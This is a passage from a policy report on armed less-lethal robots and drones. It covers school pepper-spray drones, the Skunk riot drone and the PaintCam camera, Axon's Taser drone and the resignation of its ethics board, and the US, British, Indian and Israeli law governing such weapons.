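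The Policing Project wants a moratorium, which, unlike a permanent ban, could be lifted if the evidence changes. Max Isaacs, who directs its technology work, told *Governing* that arming robots might be appropriate in some scenario, but that the evidence does not exist yet. In the meantime, its framework would bar robots from using any force and limit physical contact to cases such as rescues. *Accountability*, part of the same framework, argues that regulation should set out the permitted uses in detail rather than leave the decision to individual agencies.

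Legislators who impose a moratorium have to specify how researchers will gather the missing evidence, since a ban on use also prevents anyone from studying use. Researchers could measure collision injuries on dummies and stage scenes to test whether operators notice when someone surrenders. They could also send unarmed drones to real police calls and ask operators to record when they would have fired. None of this requires shocking or gassing a member of the public, and poor results would be a good reason not to go further.

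Police groups and their supporters argue that a ban would take away a tool that already works. According to reporting that Sinclair cites, police often use ground robots to toss tear gas or pepper spray into rooms and disable suspects before officers go in. Without the robot, an officer might have to go closer with the gas, or a siege might end in shooting. Senator Justice similarly promises that drones would protect officers "without ever needing to use deadly force", a claim that goes well beyond any evidence about their use. Police can also point out that *Graham* already forbids unreasonable force, whatever tool they use.

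Robots can also end a siege without using a weapon. In Los Angeles County in 2016, deputies distracted an armed suspect with helicopters and loudspeakers while a robot with a claw crept up behind him and took his rifle, according to Sinclair's source. Officers who can send in a robot to look, talk or take a gun have less need for one that fires gas, so police would have to show that the gas was also necessary in the sieges they ended successfully.

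Police and EFF disagree less than their slogans suggest. The police argument mainly supports using remotely operated gas against one armed person indoors, while EFF's worry that emergency equipment will spread into everyday policing is mainly about drones, protests and ordinary calls. A law could treat these cases differently. EFF would reply that exceptions tend to grow, and that warning is fair for any exception police can invoke without a warrant, a supervisor's approval or a public report.

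### Britain, India and Israel

Britain's main check on less-lethal weapons comes before police can use them. The Firearms Act 1968 makes Tasers and pepper spray prohibited weapons for the public, though police may hold them. Under a national code of practice, new less-lethal weapons for police undergo technical evaluation and an independent medical assessment before the Home Secretary decides whether to authorise them. Officers who use them must comply with the Human Rights Act and the general legal requirement that force be reasonable.

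British ministers sometimes refuse to authorise a weapon. London bought three second-hand water cannon in 2014 without waiting for authorisation, and in 2015 the Home Secretary, Theresa May, refused to license them, partly because of the risk of serious injuries such as broken backs. An American city would not have needed national medical approval for the same vehicles. The British process concentrates on the weapon itself. A drone-mounted Taser would probably need a fresh assessment, but an autonomous version would also need a different kind of review, because doctors who study electric shocks are not well placed to judge software that selects people as targets.

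India's general law on crowds gives police much more freedom. When Haryana used drones to drop tear gas on farmers in February 2024, the Code of Criminal Procedure let magistrates and senior local police order an unlawful assembly of five or more people to disperse, and use force if they refused. The code that replaced it that July keeps this power. Neither code mentions drones, so the law treats tear gas dropped from a drone much like tear gas fired from a launcher. Policing in India is also a state responsibility, so Haryana's officers had no ordinary authority over a crowd in Punjab. Punjab's complaint about shells landing on its side of the border therefore raised a legal issue as well as a diplomatic one.

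In Israel, the rules depend on who uses the weapon and where. Police inside the country work under domestic law and internal procedures, while soldiers in the West Bank follow military orders. The army does not publish its open-fire rules in full. After police killed 13 people during protests in October 2000, a state inquiry, the Or Commission, recommended in 2003 that police stop using rubber-coated metal bullets. Police largely replaced them with sponge rounds inside Israel, but soldiers kept firing rubber-coated bullets in the West Bank. Israel used tear gas drones in Gaza before its police began using them inside the country.

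## Schools, guards and property owners as users

In 2026, a few American schools began installing pepper-spray drones flown by a private company's pilots rather than by police. Many of the rules on police force therefore don't apply to the drones, or apply only if a court treats the pilots as agents of the state. Other firms have offered less-lethal machines to homeowners and to mining companies facing strikes. These buyers are subject mainly to the ordinary law on assault and injury.

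### The school drones

Mithril Defense, an Austin, Texas, company that trades as Campus Guardian Angel, keeps drones in boxes in school corridors and ceilings. When a teacher raises the alarm with a panic button or a phone app, a pilot in Austin takes control of a drone. The pilots see the school's camera feeds laid over a three-dimensional model of the building, according to The Colorado Sun (2026), and teachers can use the app to talk to a dispatcher and a paramedic.

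The pilot first orders the attacker to stop through a speaker on the drone. If that fails, the pilot can turn on sirens and strobe lights, spray pepper gel and ram the attacker. DroneXL (2026), a drone news site, praises the company for leaving each of these decisions to a trained person. The drones are remotely operated weapons. The Colorado Sun reports that they weigh 2.5 pounds, less than earlier reports said. At 60 miles an hour, a drone of that weight still carries about 410 joules of kinetic energy, more than the older plastic bullet did.

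The company aims to respond within five seconds of an alert, reach the attacker within 15 and stop the attack within a minute. Its chief executive, Justin Marston, says most school shootings are over in 120 seconds. The flight is feasible, because each school has dozens of drones, and at the indoor speeds DroneXL gives, 30 to 50 miles an hour, a drone covers about 130 to 220 metres in ten seconds. Responding within five seconds is harder, because someone has to decide in that time whether the alert is real. The targets are also measured from the alert, which may come well after the first shot.

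Deltona High School in Florida, with about 1,700 students, was the first to install the system. *Could drones stop a school shooter?* (Roebuck, 2026) reported that by October 2026 the school's drones were ready for remote pilots to deploy. Florida gave $557,000 for Deltona and two other schools, then another $564,500 for the following year, according to News4JAX's *Florida approves $564K for school‑safety drone program; state spending tops $1M* (2026). Georgia set aside about $550,000 for five schools. DroneXL named all five in June, but The Philadelphia Inquirer reported in late July that the state had not finalised the list. In Colorado, John Adams Academy, a new charter school, is paying for its own drones.

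School districts in Texas, the company's home state, have been more hesitant. Two that DroneLife contacted in 2025 seemed uninterested in the armed part of the service, though one of them, Boerne, later tested it. Boerne ISD's *Board of Trustees Agenda Item* (2025) was a request for the school board to approve an agreement for a "proof of concept", but by March 2026 the district had not signed a financial contract.

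The company has quoted its prices in several ways that are hard to reconcile. The right-hand column applies each price to a school like Deltona, with 1,700 students, 39 drones and an assumed floor area of 200,000 square feet.

| Price | Reported by | Cost for such a school |
|---|---|---|
| $9,000 for a box of three drones | The Washington Times, November 2025 | $117,000 |
| About $20 per student a year (an outside economist's estimate) | The Washington Times, November 2025 | $34,000 a year |
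| About $8 per student a month | The Texas Tribune, March 2026 | $163,200 a year |
| 50 cents per square foot a year, equipment included | Blad, May 2026 | $100,000 a year |
| 25 cents per square foot a year, after buying the equipment | Blad, May 2026 | $50,000 a year |

The economist Marguerite Roza of Georgetown University told The Washington Times that the drones looked like a bargain compared with a full-time security officer, who costs about $220 per student. The monthly price in The Texas Tribune's *Photos* comes to $96 a year, nearly five times her estimate for the drones. The comparison with an officer is also of limited use, since Marston told Blad (2026), in *Drones to Stop School Shootings*, that schools with drones will still need officers.

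### What a pilot programme can measure

Nobody has used the drones in a real shooting, and the present trials almost certainly won't change that. Blad's newspaper, Education Week, counted 13 school shootings with injuries or deaths between January and 21 May 2026. Suppose there are 30 in a full year, spread over roughly 130,000 American schools:

130,000 ÷ 30 ≈ 4,300 years between shootings at an average school

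4,300 ÷ 9 ≈ 480 years between shootings at any of nine schools

High schools face more risk than primary schools, but even ten times the average risk would mean one shooting in about 48 years.

Florida plans to count violent incidents, measure response times and ask parents, students and staff whether they feel safer. It will learn nothing about shootings from the count. Marston says that the University of Florida will study how much faster drones reach a shooter than officers do. That is useful to know, but it is harder to find out whether a person with a rifle stops firing once the drone arrives. Laura Carno, who trains teachers to use guns in a crisis, told The Washington Times that a killer "can continue to shoot through distractions". Researchers could test her claim by having volunteers fire marking rounds at targets, with and without drone pilots trying to stop them, and comparing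 the number of hits.

False alarms will be far more common than real shootings. If each of the nine schools had one false report of a gunman every five years, which is a guess, the pilots would face nearly two a year, or more than 800 for each real shooting. How the pilots respond to false alarms may matter more to students' safety than how well they fight a gunman.

The company relies mainly on school officers and local police to verify a threat. Its staff also listen to the teacher who raised the alarm. Khristof Oborski, its director of tactical operations, told The Colorado Sun that "frantic and screaming" callers are a strong sign of a real attack. That seems a poor test, because a teacher who mistakes fireworks for gunfire will also scream, and one hiding from a gunman may whisper.

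Campus Guardian Angel's *Master Security Services Agreement* (2025), a draft contract with the Boerne district, is inconsistent about when the control room should launch. One passage directs the control room to try to validate the threat and launch if it judges this appropriate. A few lines later, the draft says that the control room "shall deploy" on receiving a distress signal, with no such condition. The contract also lets an automated gun detector raise the alarm, but it defines a "False Alarm" as one that a person triggered by hand, so a count under that definition would leave out the software's mistakes.

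### Doors, bystanders and money

Schools respond to a gunman by locking doors, which the drones can't open. A drone can break a window with its metal lance, but not if the glass is coated in ballistic film, which some schools have fitted to keep gunmen out. In *Pepper Spray Drones in Schools* (Magill, 2025), Marston says that if the attacker shuts himself in, drones can guard the area and then fly ahead of police once someone opens the door. That plan is reasonable if nobody else is in the room, but in the 2022 massacre in Uvalde, Texas, which inspired Marston to start the company, the gunman was in a classroom with children.

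Michael Dorn, a school safety consultant, told Blad that finding the attacker may be the bigger problem. Several teachers often press their buttons at once, and by the time anyone works out where the shots came from, the attacker may have moved. The company replies that its staff can speak directly to the teachers who raised the alarm. Its school cameras should also help if they cover the corridor the attacker is in.

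Curtis Lavarello, another consultant, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that a pilot might target a fleeing student, or mistake a police officer for the gunman, especially after a false alarm. The company points to the skill of its pilots, several of them professional drone racers, and says its drones are safer than a school officer's bullets. That is surely true of a single mistaken shot. Racing skill helps a pilot fly a drone down a corridor, but recognising a plainclothes officer with a gun in his hand takes different training, which is presumably why the company also employs former police and soldiers.

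The drones depend on a connection between Austin and the school. The draft contract makes the school responsible for the main internet line and has the company supply a 5G modem as a backup, where there is coverage. A power cut, or a few thousand people using their phones during an emergency, could weaken both connections.

Critics also ask what else the money could buy. Jaclyn Corin, who survived the 2018 shooting in Parkland, Florida, would rather see officials prevent gun violence than respond to it. Dorn asks whether schools have first trained their staff and practised lockdowns. Marston compares the drones to fire sprinklers, which schools install in addition to holding fire drills. The analogy would be stronger if the drones had a record like that of sprinklers, which have put out many fires and do people little harm when they go off by mistake.

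### Who decides on force

Accounts differ on who may order the gel or the ramming. The Washington Times reported in November 2025 that only a sworn officer of the school district could authorise force. In August 2026 The Colorado Sun described the control room in Texas making "second-by-second decisions" about the gel and the ramming. The policy may have changed or may differ between schools. An officer's approval would be a valuable check but hard to get within 15 seconds. Georgia also plans to test the drones at some schools that have no resource officer.

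The Louisiana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 488* (2026) allows a drone trial in up to four schools and requires the company that runs it to coordinate its training procedures with the state police and sheriffs. It doesn't specify who authorises force, what licence the pilots need or who pays for injuries, though legislators could have settled these questions when they funded the drones. From the end of 2027, the state education department must report each year on the programme's effectiveness, but the law does not specifically require a count of people hurt.

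The drones' purpose could also extend beyond stopping shooters. The Boerne draft defines an active shooter as someone shooting or trying to shoot people. Marston told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the drones wouldn't break up a schoolyard fight, but could be used if one of the students pulled a knife. A knife can kill, so there is a decent case for this. But knife incidents are much more common than shootings, and the attacker and victim may be a foot apart when the drone arrives.

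### Guard, contractor or agent of the state

The company is plainly a contractor, but whether its pilots are also security guards depends on state law. Marston acknowledged in 2025 that "private security guard licensing constraints" were among the issues his lawyers were working through. Texas requires a licence for companies that provide guards, and the Boerne draft, dated May 2025, gives the company's licence number as "Pending". Florida and Georgia also license guard companies, while Colorado leaves the matter to cities such as Denver. Legislators wrote these laws for guards who work on site, and it is unclear how they apply to a pilot in Austin who uses force in a corridor near Orlando.

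Licensing laws also tend to tie extra training and reporting requirements to guns. In Florida, a licensed guard who fires a gun on duty must report it to the state. That rule may not cover a drone pilot who sprays a student with pepper gel, because the pilot hasn't fired a gun.

The third question matters most to an injured student, because the US Constitution restrains the state and people acting for it. In *West v. Atkins* (1988), the Supreme Court held that a private doctor who treated prisoners under contract was acting for the state. A student could argue that a pilot who guards a public school under contract is also acting for the state. The company could cite *Rendell-Baker v. Kohn* (1982), in which the Court held that a private school funded almost entirely by public money was not a state actor when it dismissed staff. In cases about private guards, lower courts have often considered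 whether the guards had police powers, such as a general power of arrest. A student at John Adams Academy would first face another difficulty, because it is a charter school and courts have disagreed about when charter schools count as part of the state.

If a court treated the pilot as an agent of the state, the pilot's use of force would have to meet the same standard of reasonableness as a police officer's. The pilot might also be easier to sue than an officer. In *Richardson v. McKnight* (1997), the Supreme Court refused qualified immunity to guards at a for-profit prison, partly because competition already gives private firms reason to do the job properly.

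The pilot's legal status hardly matters when the target is a real gunman, because anyone may use reasonable force to stop a deadly attack on someone else. Legal trouble would come from targeting the wrong person, hurting a bystander or acting on a false alarm.

### Flying indoors, and Florida's weapons law

This company's drones are meant mainly for school corridors, so the doubt about whether Section 363 applies inside buildings matters a great deal to it. Marston said in 2025 that the company was talking to the FAA about approval.

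Even if the section does not apply inside schools, that would exempt only part of what the company offers. According to DroneXL, the drones can fly at up to 100 miles an hour outdoors and enter a building through a window. The Boerne draft includes a heated and cooled box for drones kept outside, such as on a roof. A drone that takes off from a roof is in airspace the FAA regulates, so the company would need permission if pepper gel counts as a dangerous weapon, which nobody has decided.

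Florida has a stricter law. Florida Legislature's *Prohibited possession, alteration, or operation of unmanned aircraft or unmanned aircraft system* (2025) makes it a felony to knowingly possess or operate a drone with an attached weapon, with no exception for schools. Calling the payload nonlethal does not exempt the aircraft, because the law's definition of a drone covers one that can carry "a lethal or nonlethal payload", according to a summary by the Florida Legislature. Whether the law bans drones armed with pepper gel depends on whether the gel counts as a "weapon".

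The definition in the Florida Legislature's *2025 Florida Statutes* (2025) includes a "chemical weapon or device". It exempts a spray of up to two ounces that is carried for self-defence and designed to be carried on the person. A sprayer mounted on a drone does not clearly meet those conditions, so on a literal reading, Florida may have paid for something that its own law makes a crime. The company could reasonably reply that the list of weapons ends with "or other deadly weapon", which suggests that everything on it should be deadly. It could also argue that legislators who fund a programme two years running presumably do not think it is a felony. But the Florida constitution bars the annual spending law from dealing with other subjects, so the grants can't have amended the weapons law. A one-line exception would remove the doubt and could set conditions, such as requiring a named person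 to approve force.

### Who pays for an injured student

Yona, in *Spicy Solution or Recipe for Disaster?*, asks who would be liable if a drone hit a child at 60 miles an hour, and whether a school would have the same qualified immunity as police. Qualified immunity protects individual officials, so a school district cannot use it as a defense against a constitutional claim. But in an ordinary injury claim, the district may have a different and often stronger protection, the immunity of public bodies, which varies widely between states.

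Texas school districts are immune from nearly all injury claims except those involving motor vehicles. Even if a court accepted that a drone was a motor vehicle, the district would be liable only for its own employees, and the pilots work for the company. A student hurt in Boerne would therefore probably have to sue the company. Florida lets people sue public bodies but caps what one person can recover unless the legislature approves more. For many years the cap was $200,000.

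Like any business, the company itself is liable if it was careless. Its pilots would have to show that they took reasonable care in an emergency, a standard that allows for some honest mistakes. The company told The Washington Times that it had insurance of up to $5 million for each bystander injured by a pepper round or a flash-bang grenade. The 2026 accounts no longer mention grenades. The Washington Times report did not mention ramming.

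The Boerne draft may give the company further protection. It defines "CGA Indemnitees" ("indemnitees" usually means people whom a contract shields from claims) and the SAFETY Act, a 2002 federal law that can limit a seller's liability if terrorists attack a site that uses its approved security technology. The definition doesn't show that the company has such approval. In any case, many school shootings would not count as terrorism, and neither would any false alarm.

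Under the draft, the company keeps its recordings of an incident for no more than three years unless the law or a legal process requires longer. In many states, the time limit for a child's injury claim does not start until the child turns 18. A child injured at ten could still sue long after the company had deleted the recordings, so parents would need to demand them early.

Yona also raises the reverse case, in which a student wounded by a gunman sues a school for *not* having drones. Colorado is the most likely place for such a suit, because its Claire Davis School Safety Act of 2015 lets victims sue public and charter schools that failed to take reasonable care against foreseeable violence. A court is unlikely to find that reasonable care requires a device nobody has used during an attack, but that could change if thousands of schools bought one.

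| Question | Present answer | Settled? |
|---|---|---|
| May a pilot use force on someone who is shooting students? | Yes, if it is reasonable | Yes |
| Do the pilots need a guard's licence? | State laws differ, and legislators wrote them for guards on site | Partly |
| Who must approve gel or ramming? | Accounts of the company's policy conflict | No |
| Does Section 363 apply in a corridor? | Probably not, but there is no ruling | No |
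| Does Florida's felony law cover pepper gel? | Its wording may | No |
| Is the pilot an agent of the state? | It depends on the contract and the pilot's powers | No |
| Who compensates a student hit by mistake? | The company, if it was careless; the school's liability varies by state | Partly |

### A riot drone for mines

In May 2014 a South African company, Desert Wolf, showed the Skunk, a drone meant for use against crowds, whereas schools can say theirs are for use against killers. The Skunk had four paintball barrels that could fire pepper balls, dye or solid plastic balls. Desert Wolf said the barrels could fire up to 80 balls a second in total and that the drone could carry 4,000, enough for 50 seconds of continuous fire. The drone was remotely operated, with one person flying it and another controlling the weapons. The company promised to record both operators to discourage them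 from becoming too aggressive.

Desert Wolf's managing director, Hennie Kieser, told the BBC that an international mining company, which he did not name, had ordered 25 of the drones at about 500,000 rand each (roughly $46,000 at the time). It isn't clear whether Desert Wolf delivered them, or whether anyone ever flew one at a strike.

Kieser hoped the Skunk would prevent another Marikana, the platinum mine where South African police shot dead 34 striking miners in 2012. This is the most serious form of the argument that less-lethal weapons can replace lethal force. But police fired those shots, and the Skunk's customer was a mine. Its guards could replace police gunfire only by using the drone when police would otherwise shoot. A mine that owned 25 of the drones could also use them at every noisy picket, long before anyone considered shooting. The International Trade Union Confederation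 called the drone repugnant, and Heyns wrote in this context about treating mineworkers as less than human.

Governments, companies and campaign groups drew up the Voluntary Principles on Security and Human Rights in 2000 for oil, gas and mining firms. Under the principles, private guards should use force only when strictly necessary and in proportion to the threat, and should respect workers' rights to assemble peacefully and bargain collectively. Firing pepper balls from a drone at a peaceful picket would breach the principles, regardless of who flew it.

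The International Code of Conduct for Private Security Service Providers, which 58 companies signed in Geneva in 2010, sets similar limits on force. It also requires weapons training, and a written report and internal inquiry whenever staff use any weapon, which would include a pepper ball as well as a firearm. The code counts work for which staff "carry or operate a weapon" as a security service, so it should cover a pilot in a distant control room.

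The code has limited reach. It binds only companies that join, it was written with unstable countries in mind, and it doesn't cover a mine that employs its own guards, because the mine isn't a security company. The association that oversees the code can investigate complaints and expel members, which hurts firms whose clients require membership, as some governments do. Unlike a court, the association can't order damages. South Africa also has binding rules. Security firms there must register with a state regulator, and since 2015 the country's aviation rules have barred operators from releasing objects or substances from a drone without official approval.

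### PaintCam Eve and the spring gun

In April 2024 a Slovenian company, OZ-IT, announced PaintCam Eve, a home security camera that fires paintballs or tear gas pellets. Software detects people and animals and compares faces with those the owner has approved. The camera warns a stranger to leave and can then fire. Unless the owner approved each shot by phone, it would be a fully autonomous weapon, able to fire while the owner was asleep or away, and one of the few advertised to consumers. OZ-IT planned to raise money on Kickstarter. It is unclear whether any customer received a working camera, and there is no confirmed case of one firing at an intruder.

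Courts have already dealt with a much cruder version. Edward and Bertha Briney owned an empty farmhouse in Iowa that people kept breaking into. They boarded up the windows and put up no-trespassing signs, and in 1967 they tied a shotgun to a bed and ran a wire from the trigger to the bedroom door. Marvin Katko, who had come to take old bottles and jars, opened the door and lost much of his lower leg. In *Katko v. Briney* (1971), the Iowa Supreme Court upheld a jury's award of $30,000 to him, although he had pleaded guilty to theft.

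The court reasoned that human safety matters more in law than property. An owner may not use force likely to kill or seriously injure someone merely to protect property, and may not use a machine to do what he could not lawfully do in person. Mr Briney could not lawfully have shot Katko for stealing jars if he had been in the bedroom himself, so he could not set up a gun to shoot him.

A paintball camera differs from the Brineys' shotgun in two ways: it is less dangerous, and it looks before it shoots.

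The lower danger helps the owner, because *Katko* concerned force likely to kill or maim. The American Law Institute, whose summaries of the law many courts follow, proposed a separate rule for milder devices. An owner may use a device that is unlikely to cause serious harm if it is reasonably necessary, reasonable in the circumstances, and either customary or made known to intruders by a warning. This is why people may put barbed wire on a wall. PaintCam's spoken warning might satisfy the last condition, at least for intruders who can hear and understand it. But a paintball can blind an eye, so a camera that fires at head height might count as likely to cause serious harm, and the rule in *Katko* would then apply.

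Face recognition only partly answers the legal objection to automatic weapons that guard property. In *People v. Ceballos* (1974), a man had rigged a pistol to fire when anyone opened his garage, and it hit a 16-year-old boy in the face. The California Supreme Court upheld the man's conviction for assault and observed that deadly mechanical devices are "without mercy or discretion". A seller could argue that face recognition supplies that discretion, and the software can spare the owner's family and perhaps small children. But it identifies whether a person is known, not whether they have a right to be there. It would not recognise a postal worker, a firefighter or a neighbour reporting a gas leak, all of whom are allowed to walk up to the door.

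An owner who was present would make few of these mistakes and would generally be liable for those he did make. Under the American Law Institute's rule, an owner who uses force on someone entitled to be on the land is liable even if he honestly took them for a trespasser, unless the visitor caused the error. If an owner may use a machine to do only what he could do in person, he should be equally liable for the camera's mistakes, however carefully he chose it. PaintCam would therefore be a poor choice for a homeowner who gets regular deliveries.

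The principle in *Katko* extends to a less-lethal device that identifies its target, but it limits such devices rather than banning them. The leading spring-gun cases involved devices that could not tell one visitor from another, and a court could still be more lenient about one that can. This might happen in Texas. The state's penal code permits a device to protect property if it is not designed to kill or seriously injure, the owner knows of no substantial risk that it will, and using it is reasonable in the circumstances as the owner reasonably believes them to be "when he installs the device". A Texan charged with assault would therefore defend the settings he chose at installation, even if the device later shot a firefighter.

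## Company promises, product rules and export controls

The manufacturer of an armed camera or drone decides what it can carry, how it picks out people and who may buy it before any court considers whether it should have fired. Few laws govern those decisions. No American agency has to approve a Taser or a pepper sprayer before a company sells it, and the European Union's rules on AI and machinery cover only parts of an armed police robot. Export law is stricter about electric-shock devices and tear gas, but mostly doesn't cover how a machine chooses its targets. In the United States, much therefore depends on what manufacturers have promised not to make.

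### Axon and its ethics board

Axon set up an AI ethics board in about 2018, with outside experts in technology, policing and civil liberties. The board could only advise, but Axon sometimes followed its advice. For example, Axon agreed not to put face recognition on its body cameras and gave up a tool for collecting data from social media, according to the Policing Project's *Axon Ethics Board Members Resign Over Company's Plan to Build Taser-Equipped Drones* (2022).

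Axon first raised the idea of a Taser drone with its AI ethics board more than a year before announcing it. In that version, police would use the drone only where an officer might otherwise fire a gun. In spring 2022 the board voted 8 to 4 against even a small pilot. Members knew Axon might go ahead anyway, so they also specified the controls a responsible pilot would need, according to the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022).

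On 24 May 2022 a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers in Uvalde, Texas. On 2 June Axon announced a plan to install Taser drones in schools and other public places and link them to live surveillance cameras. Axon's ethics board had never considered the drone as an answer to mass shootings, and had warned the company for years against real-time surveillance. In The Markup's *Axon’s Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones*, Barry Friedman, the board's former chair, said he had begged Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, to consult the board first. Smith said he went public partly because the police response in Uvalde had left him "catastrophically disappointed". Friedman replied, in MPR News' *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign*, that there was no need to rush because the drone was a couple of years away even on Axon's best timeline.

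Nine of the board's 12 or 13 members (accounts differ) resigned on 6 June. Axon paused the project the same day, and Smith called the school drone "an idea, not a product" in a statement quoted in Police Magazine's *Axon Pauses Development of Active Shooter Response Drone* (2022).

In April 2023 Axon wrote that it saw opportunities to explore "less-lethal robotic payloads" after more research. That July it bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian manufacturer of drones and ground robots. Sky-Hero had already developed a "distraction" device for some of its machines. The device is as loud as a semi-automatic rifle and comes close to being a less-lethal payload itself. In September 2023 Axon told The Markup that it had no Taser drone for sale but was still exploring the concept. It had also pledged never to build lethal drones.

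By then Axon had replaced the ethics board with a council that advises on a limited number of products each year. An Axon executive leads it, and The Markup found none of the council's reports on the company's website.

Axon argues that it should continue because the drones would save lives. It estimated that police could probably have used a less-lethal drone instead of lethal force in 57% of fatal police shootings, and that drones and better handheld Tasers together might avert up to 72%. Axon did not share the analysis when The Markup asked about it, so outsiders can't tell how it counted shootings that were over before any drone could have arrived.

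Axon does not seem to have made a clear public statement in 2026 about whether it still plans to arm drones. The nearest evidence is a lobbying disclosure for the last quarter of 2025, in which Axon (2026) reported spending $710,000. The subjects it listed include the bill for a pilot programme on armed police drones, a bill to take some Tasers out of gun law, and federal policy on indoor police drones. The drone bill would benefit Axon, though listing it does not prove that the company supports it. The Office of Senator Jim Justice names the Taser as an example of what the drones could carry, and the bill would require any drone in the programme to be made in the United States, which would exclude Chinese competitors.

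### The robot makers' pledge

In October 2022 six robotics companies published an open letter promising not to arm their general-purpose robots or help anyone else do so. The signatories were Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and the Chinese company Unitree. Crowe (2022) explains in *Open letter pledges not to weaponize robots* that they were reacting to online videos of guns strapped to robots, including robots the signatories had made.

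The letter is non-binding and loosely worded. The companies promise to review customers' plans "when possible" and to "explore" technical features that could reduce the risk, but they do not commit to installing any. They do not define "weapon", so it is unclear whether a pepper sprayer counts. They also say they are "not taking issue with existing technologies" that governments use for defence and law enforcement, which would seem to exempt a police bomb-disposal robot with a shotgun-like attachment, such as Oakland's.

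However, the signatories said their own commitment was not enough and asked for legislation. After the letter, Boston Dynamics backed an earlier version of the Massachusetts bill on armed robots. A company that lobbies for a law binding its customers and rivals takes its promise more seriously than one that only signs a letter.

### Skydio changes its position

Skydio is one of the biggest suppliers of drones to American police and provides whole fleets for first-responder programmes. In June 2026 a podcast host asked its chief executive, Adam Bry, about the belief that Skydio restricted the military from arming its drones. Bry said the company had "gotten some things wrong" by leading people to think it would prevent this. He called it "ultimately misguided" to sit in a Silicon Valley office and ban uses of the technology that seem bad, according to EFF.

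EFF concluded that Skydio will not restrict what any of its customers do. Bry was talking only about soldiers, but his reasoning, that elected governments and not companies should decide how public servants use their equipment, is respectable and would apply just as well to police. But American soldiers already work under the laws of war and a directive on autonomous weapons, while police in many states have no rule on arming drones. If a manufacturer drops its own restriction in those states, no specific rule replaces it.

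On 5 November 2026 Axon announced that it would invest a further $1.2 billion in Skydio and become its exclusive distributor to public safety agencies in the United States and Canada. The investment adds about 20% to Axon's ownership, and the companies expect to complete the transactions in late 2026 and early 2027, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Axon to Invest $1.2B in Skydio, Gain Exclusive Public Safety Distribution Rights* (2026). Page (2026) reports in *Axon invests $1.2B in Skydio after companies reject acquisition* that the two considered a full acquisition, but Skydio will stay independent and keep control of its defence business, and Axon's stake has no voting rights.

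The partnership dates from 2021, when Axon became Skydio's exclusive reseller to public safety agencies. The new deal's announced purpose is to expand first-responder programmes, whose drones carry cameras, and it is not evidence of a plan to arm them. But Axon, which makes the Taser, will control sales of a leading police drone to North American agencies. If it decided to sell a Taser attachment, it would already have the customers, the contracts and the drone. Skydio could refuse to make its drones compatible, but it would be refusing the company it mainly relies on to reach police customers.

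### What the promises achieve

Axon's pause shows that a company's promise can work for a while. The resignations led Axon to pause the project four days after announcing it, and a legislature could hardly have acted that fast. No American school is known to have had a Taser drone.

But Axon's pause did not bind its rivals. Mithril Defense later sold pepper-spray drones for schools, and by 2026 Florida and Georgia had set aside public money for them. When one company holds back because of public disapproval, a smaller company with less reputation to lose can take the market. Ryan Calo, a law professor who resigned from Axon's board, told The Markup that "law needs to be a backstop".

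A buyer can make a company's promise harder to break by writing it into a contract. A city might require its drone supplier to sell no weapon attachments, to block those made by other companies, and to refund the purchase price if the supplier changes its policy. These terms would protect only that city, and only against a change of policy by the supplier. A police chief who wanted armed drones could agree with the supplier to delete the terms, unless the city council had to approve the change.

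### American product law

Consumer safety law has covered the Taser at some times and not others over the past 50 years, depending on what propels its darts. In November 1975 lawyers for the Consumer Product Safety Commission concluded that the agency could regulate the Taser because the federal firearms bureau did not consider it a gun. The first Taser used a little gunpowder, but the bureau thought its darts were too slow to count as projectiles. According to the commission's *Jurisdiction over the Taser Public Defender*, the bureau relied on army research showing that an object must hit bare skin at 125 to 170 feet per second to break it.

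Four months later the firearms bureau reversed its position and classified the Taser as a firearm. Consumer safety law excludes firearms, so a second opinion, *Jurisdiction over the Taser Public Defender* (Michael, 1976), concluded that the Commission had no power over the Taser after all.

Gun law governs who may make, sell and own a weapon, but federal law sets no design safety standards for guns made in the United States, according to Giffords, a gun control group. A Taser classed as a gun therefore required background checks but no federal test of what it does to the body.

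Most Tasers now use compressed nitrogen and are not guns under federal law. One police model, the TASER 10, uses an explosive propellant for longer range and is legally a gun, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Stun Guns, TASERs, and other Conducted Energy Devices* (2024). The Consumer Product Safety Commission could in principle set standards or seek recalls for the nitrogen models sold to the public, but it does not approve products before sale. Equipment sold only to police is not a consumer product. The law also excludes aircraft, so armed drones may be outside the Commission's authority regardless of who buys them.

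#### The bill to reclassify Tasers

In February 2026 the U.S. House of Representatives passed the *Law-Enforcement Innovate to De-Escalate Act* by 233 votes to 185 and sent it to the Senate. The bill would take "less-than-lethal projectile devices" out of gun law. To qualify, a device must not fire ordinary ammunition or be easy to convert to do so, and its projectiles may not exceed 500 feet per second. It must also be "designed and intended" for use in a way unlikely to kill or seriously injure.

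The attorney general would have 90 days to classify a device that someone submits, but the bill requires no medical tests or injury records. Its speed limit is a weak substitute. It is about three to four times the speed at which the army found that objects break the skin, and the bill sets no limit on weight. The old plastic bullet that broke people's ribs weighed 134.5 grams. At 500 feet per second, or 152.4 metres per second, it would carry:

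½ × 0.1345 × 152.4² ≈ 1,560 joules

That is nearly five times its actual energy and about three times the energy of a common pistol bullet. An official would surely reject such a round as likely to cause serious injury. But the speed limit would allow the round, so the decision would rest on the official's view of the design.

The House Ways and Means Committee's *House Passes Ways and Means Legislation to Provide Better Access* (2026) argues that taxing these devices like guns can raise costs and slow the adoption of life-saving technology. Giffords' *Why We Care About the New Taser Bill in Congress* counters that police already buy them without background checks or the federal gun tax, so the bill would mainly open a civilian market. The White House Office of Management and Budget's *Statement of Administration Policy* (2026) partly supports Giffords on this point, saying the bill would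 make the devices more accessible to "law enforcement and American citizens".

Under the change, a private drone owner who wants to mount a Taser with an explosive propellant on a drone would no longer need a background check to buy the Taser, and it would not need a serial number. Supporters can point out that people already buy nitrogen Tasers without a federal check, but the newer propellant gives more range, which a drone pilot would want.

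The bill probably would not bring these devices back under consumer safety law either. That law excludes anything subject to the federal gun tax, even items exempted from the tax, and the bill works by creating an exemption. A Taser like the TASER 10 could therefore no longer require a background check as a gun but still be outside the Commission's authority because it counts as one under consumer safety law. Congress could prevent this by adding one sentence.

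#### Other agencies

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates devices meant to treat people or affect how their bodies work, but it has not treated police Tasers as medical devices. It does regulate lasers, under a separate law on products that emit radiation. A company selling a laser dazzler must certify that the dazzler meets a federal performance standard or get permission to depart from the standard.

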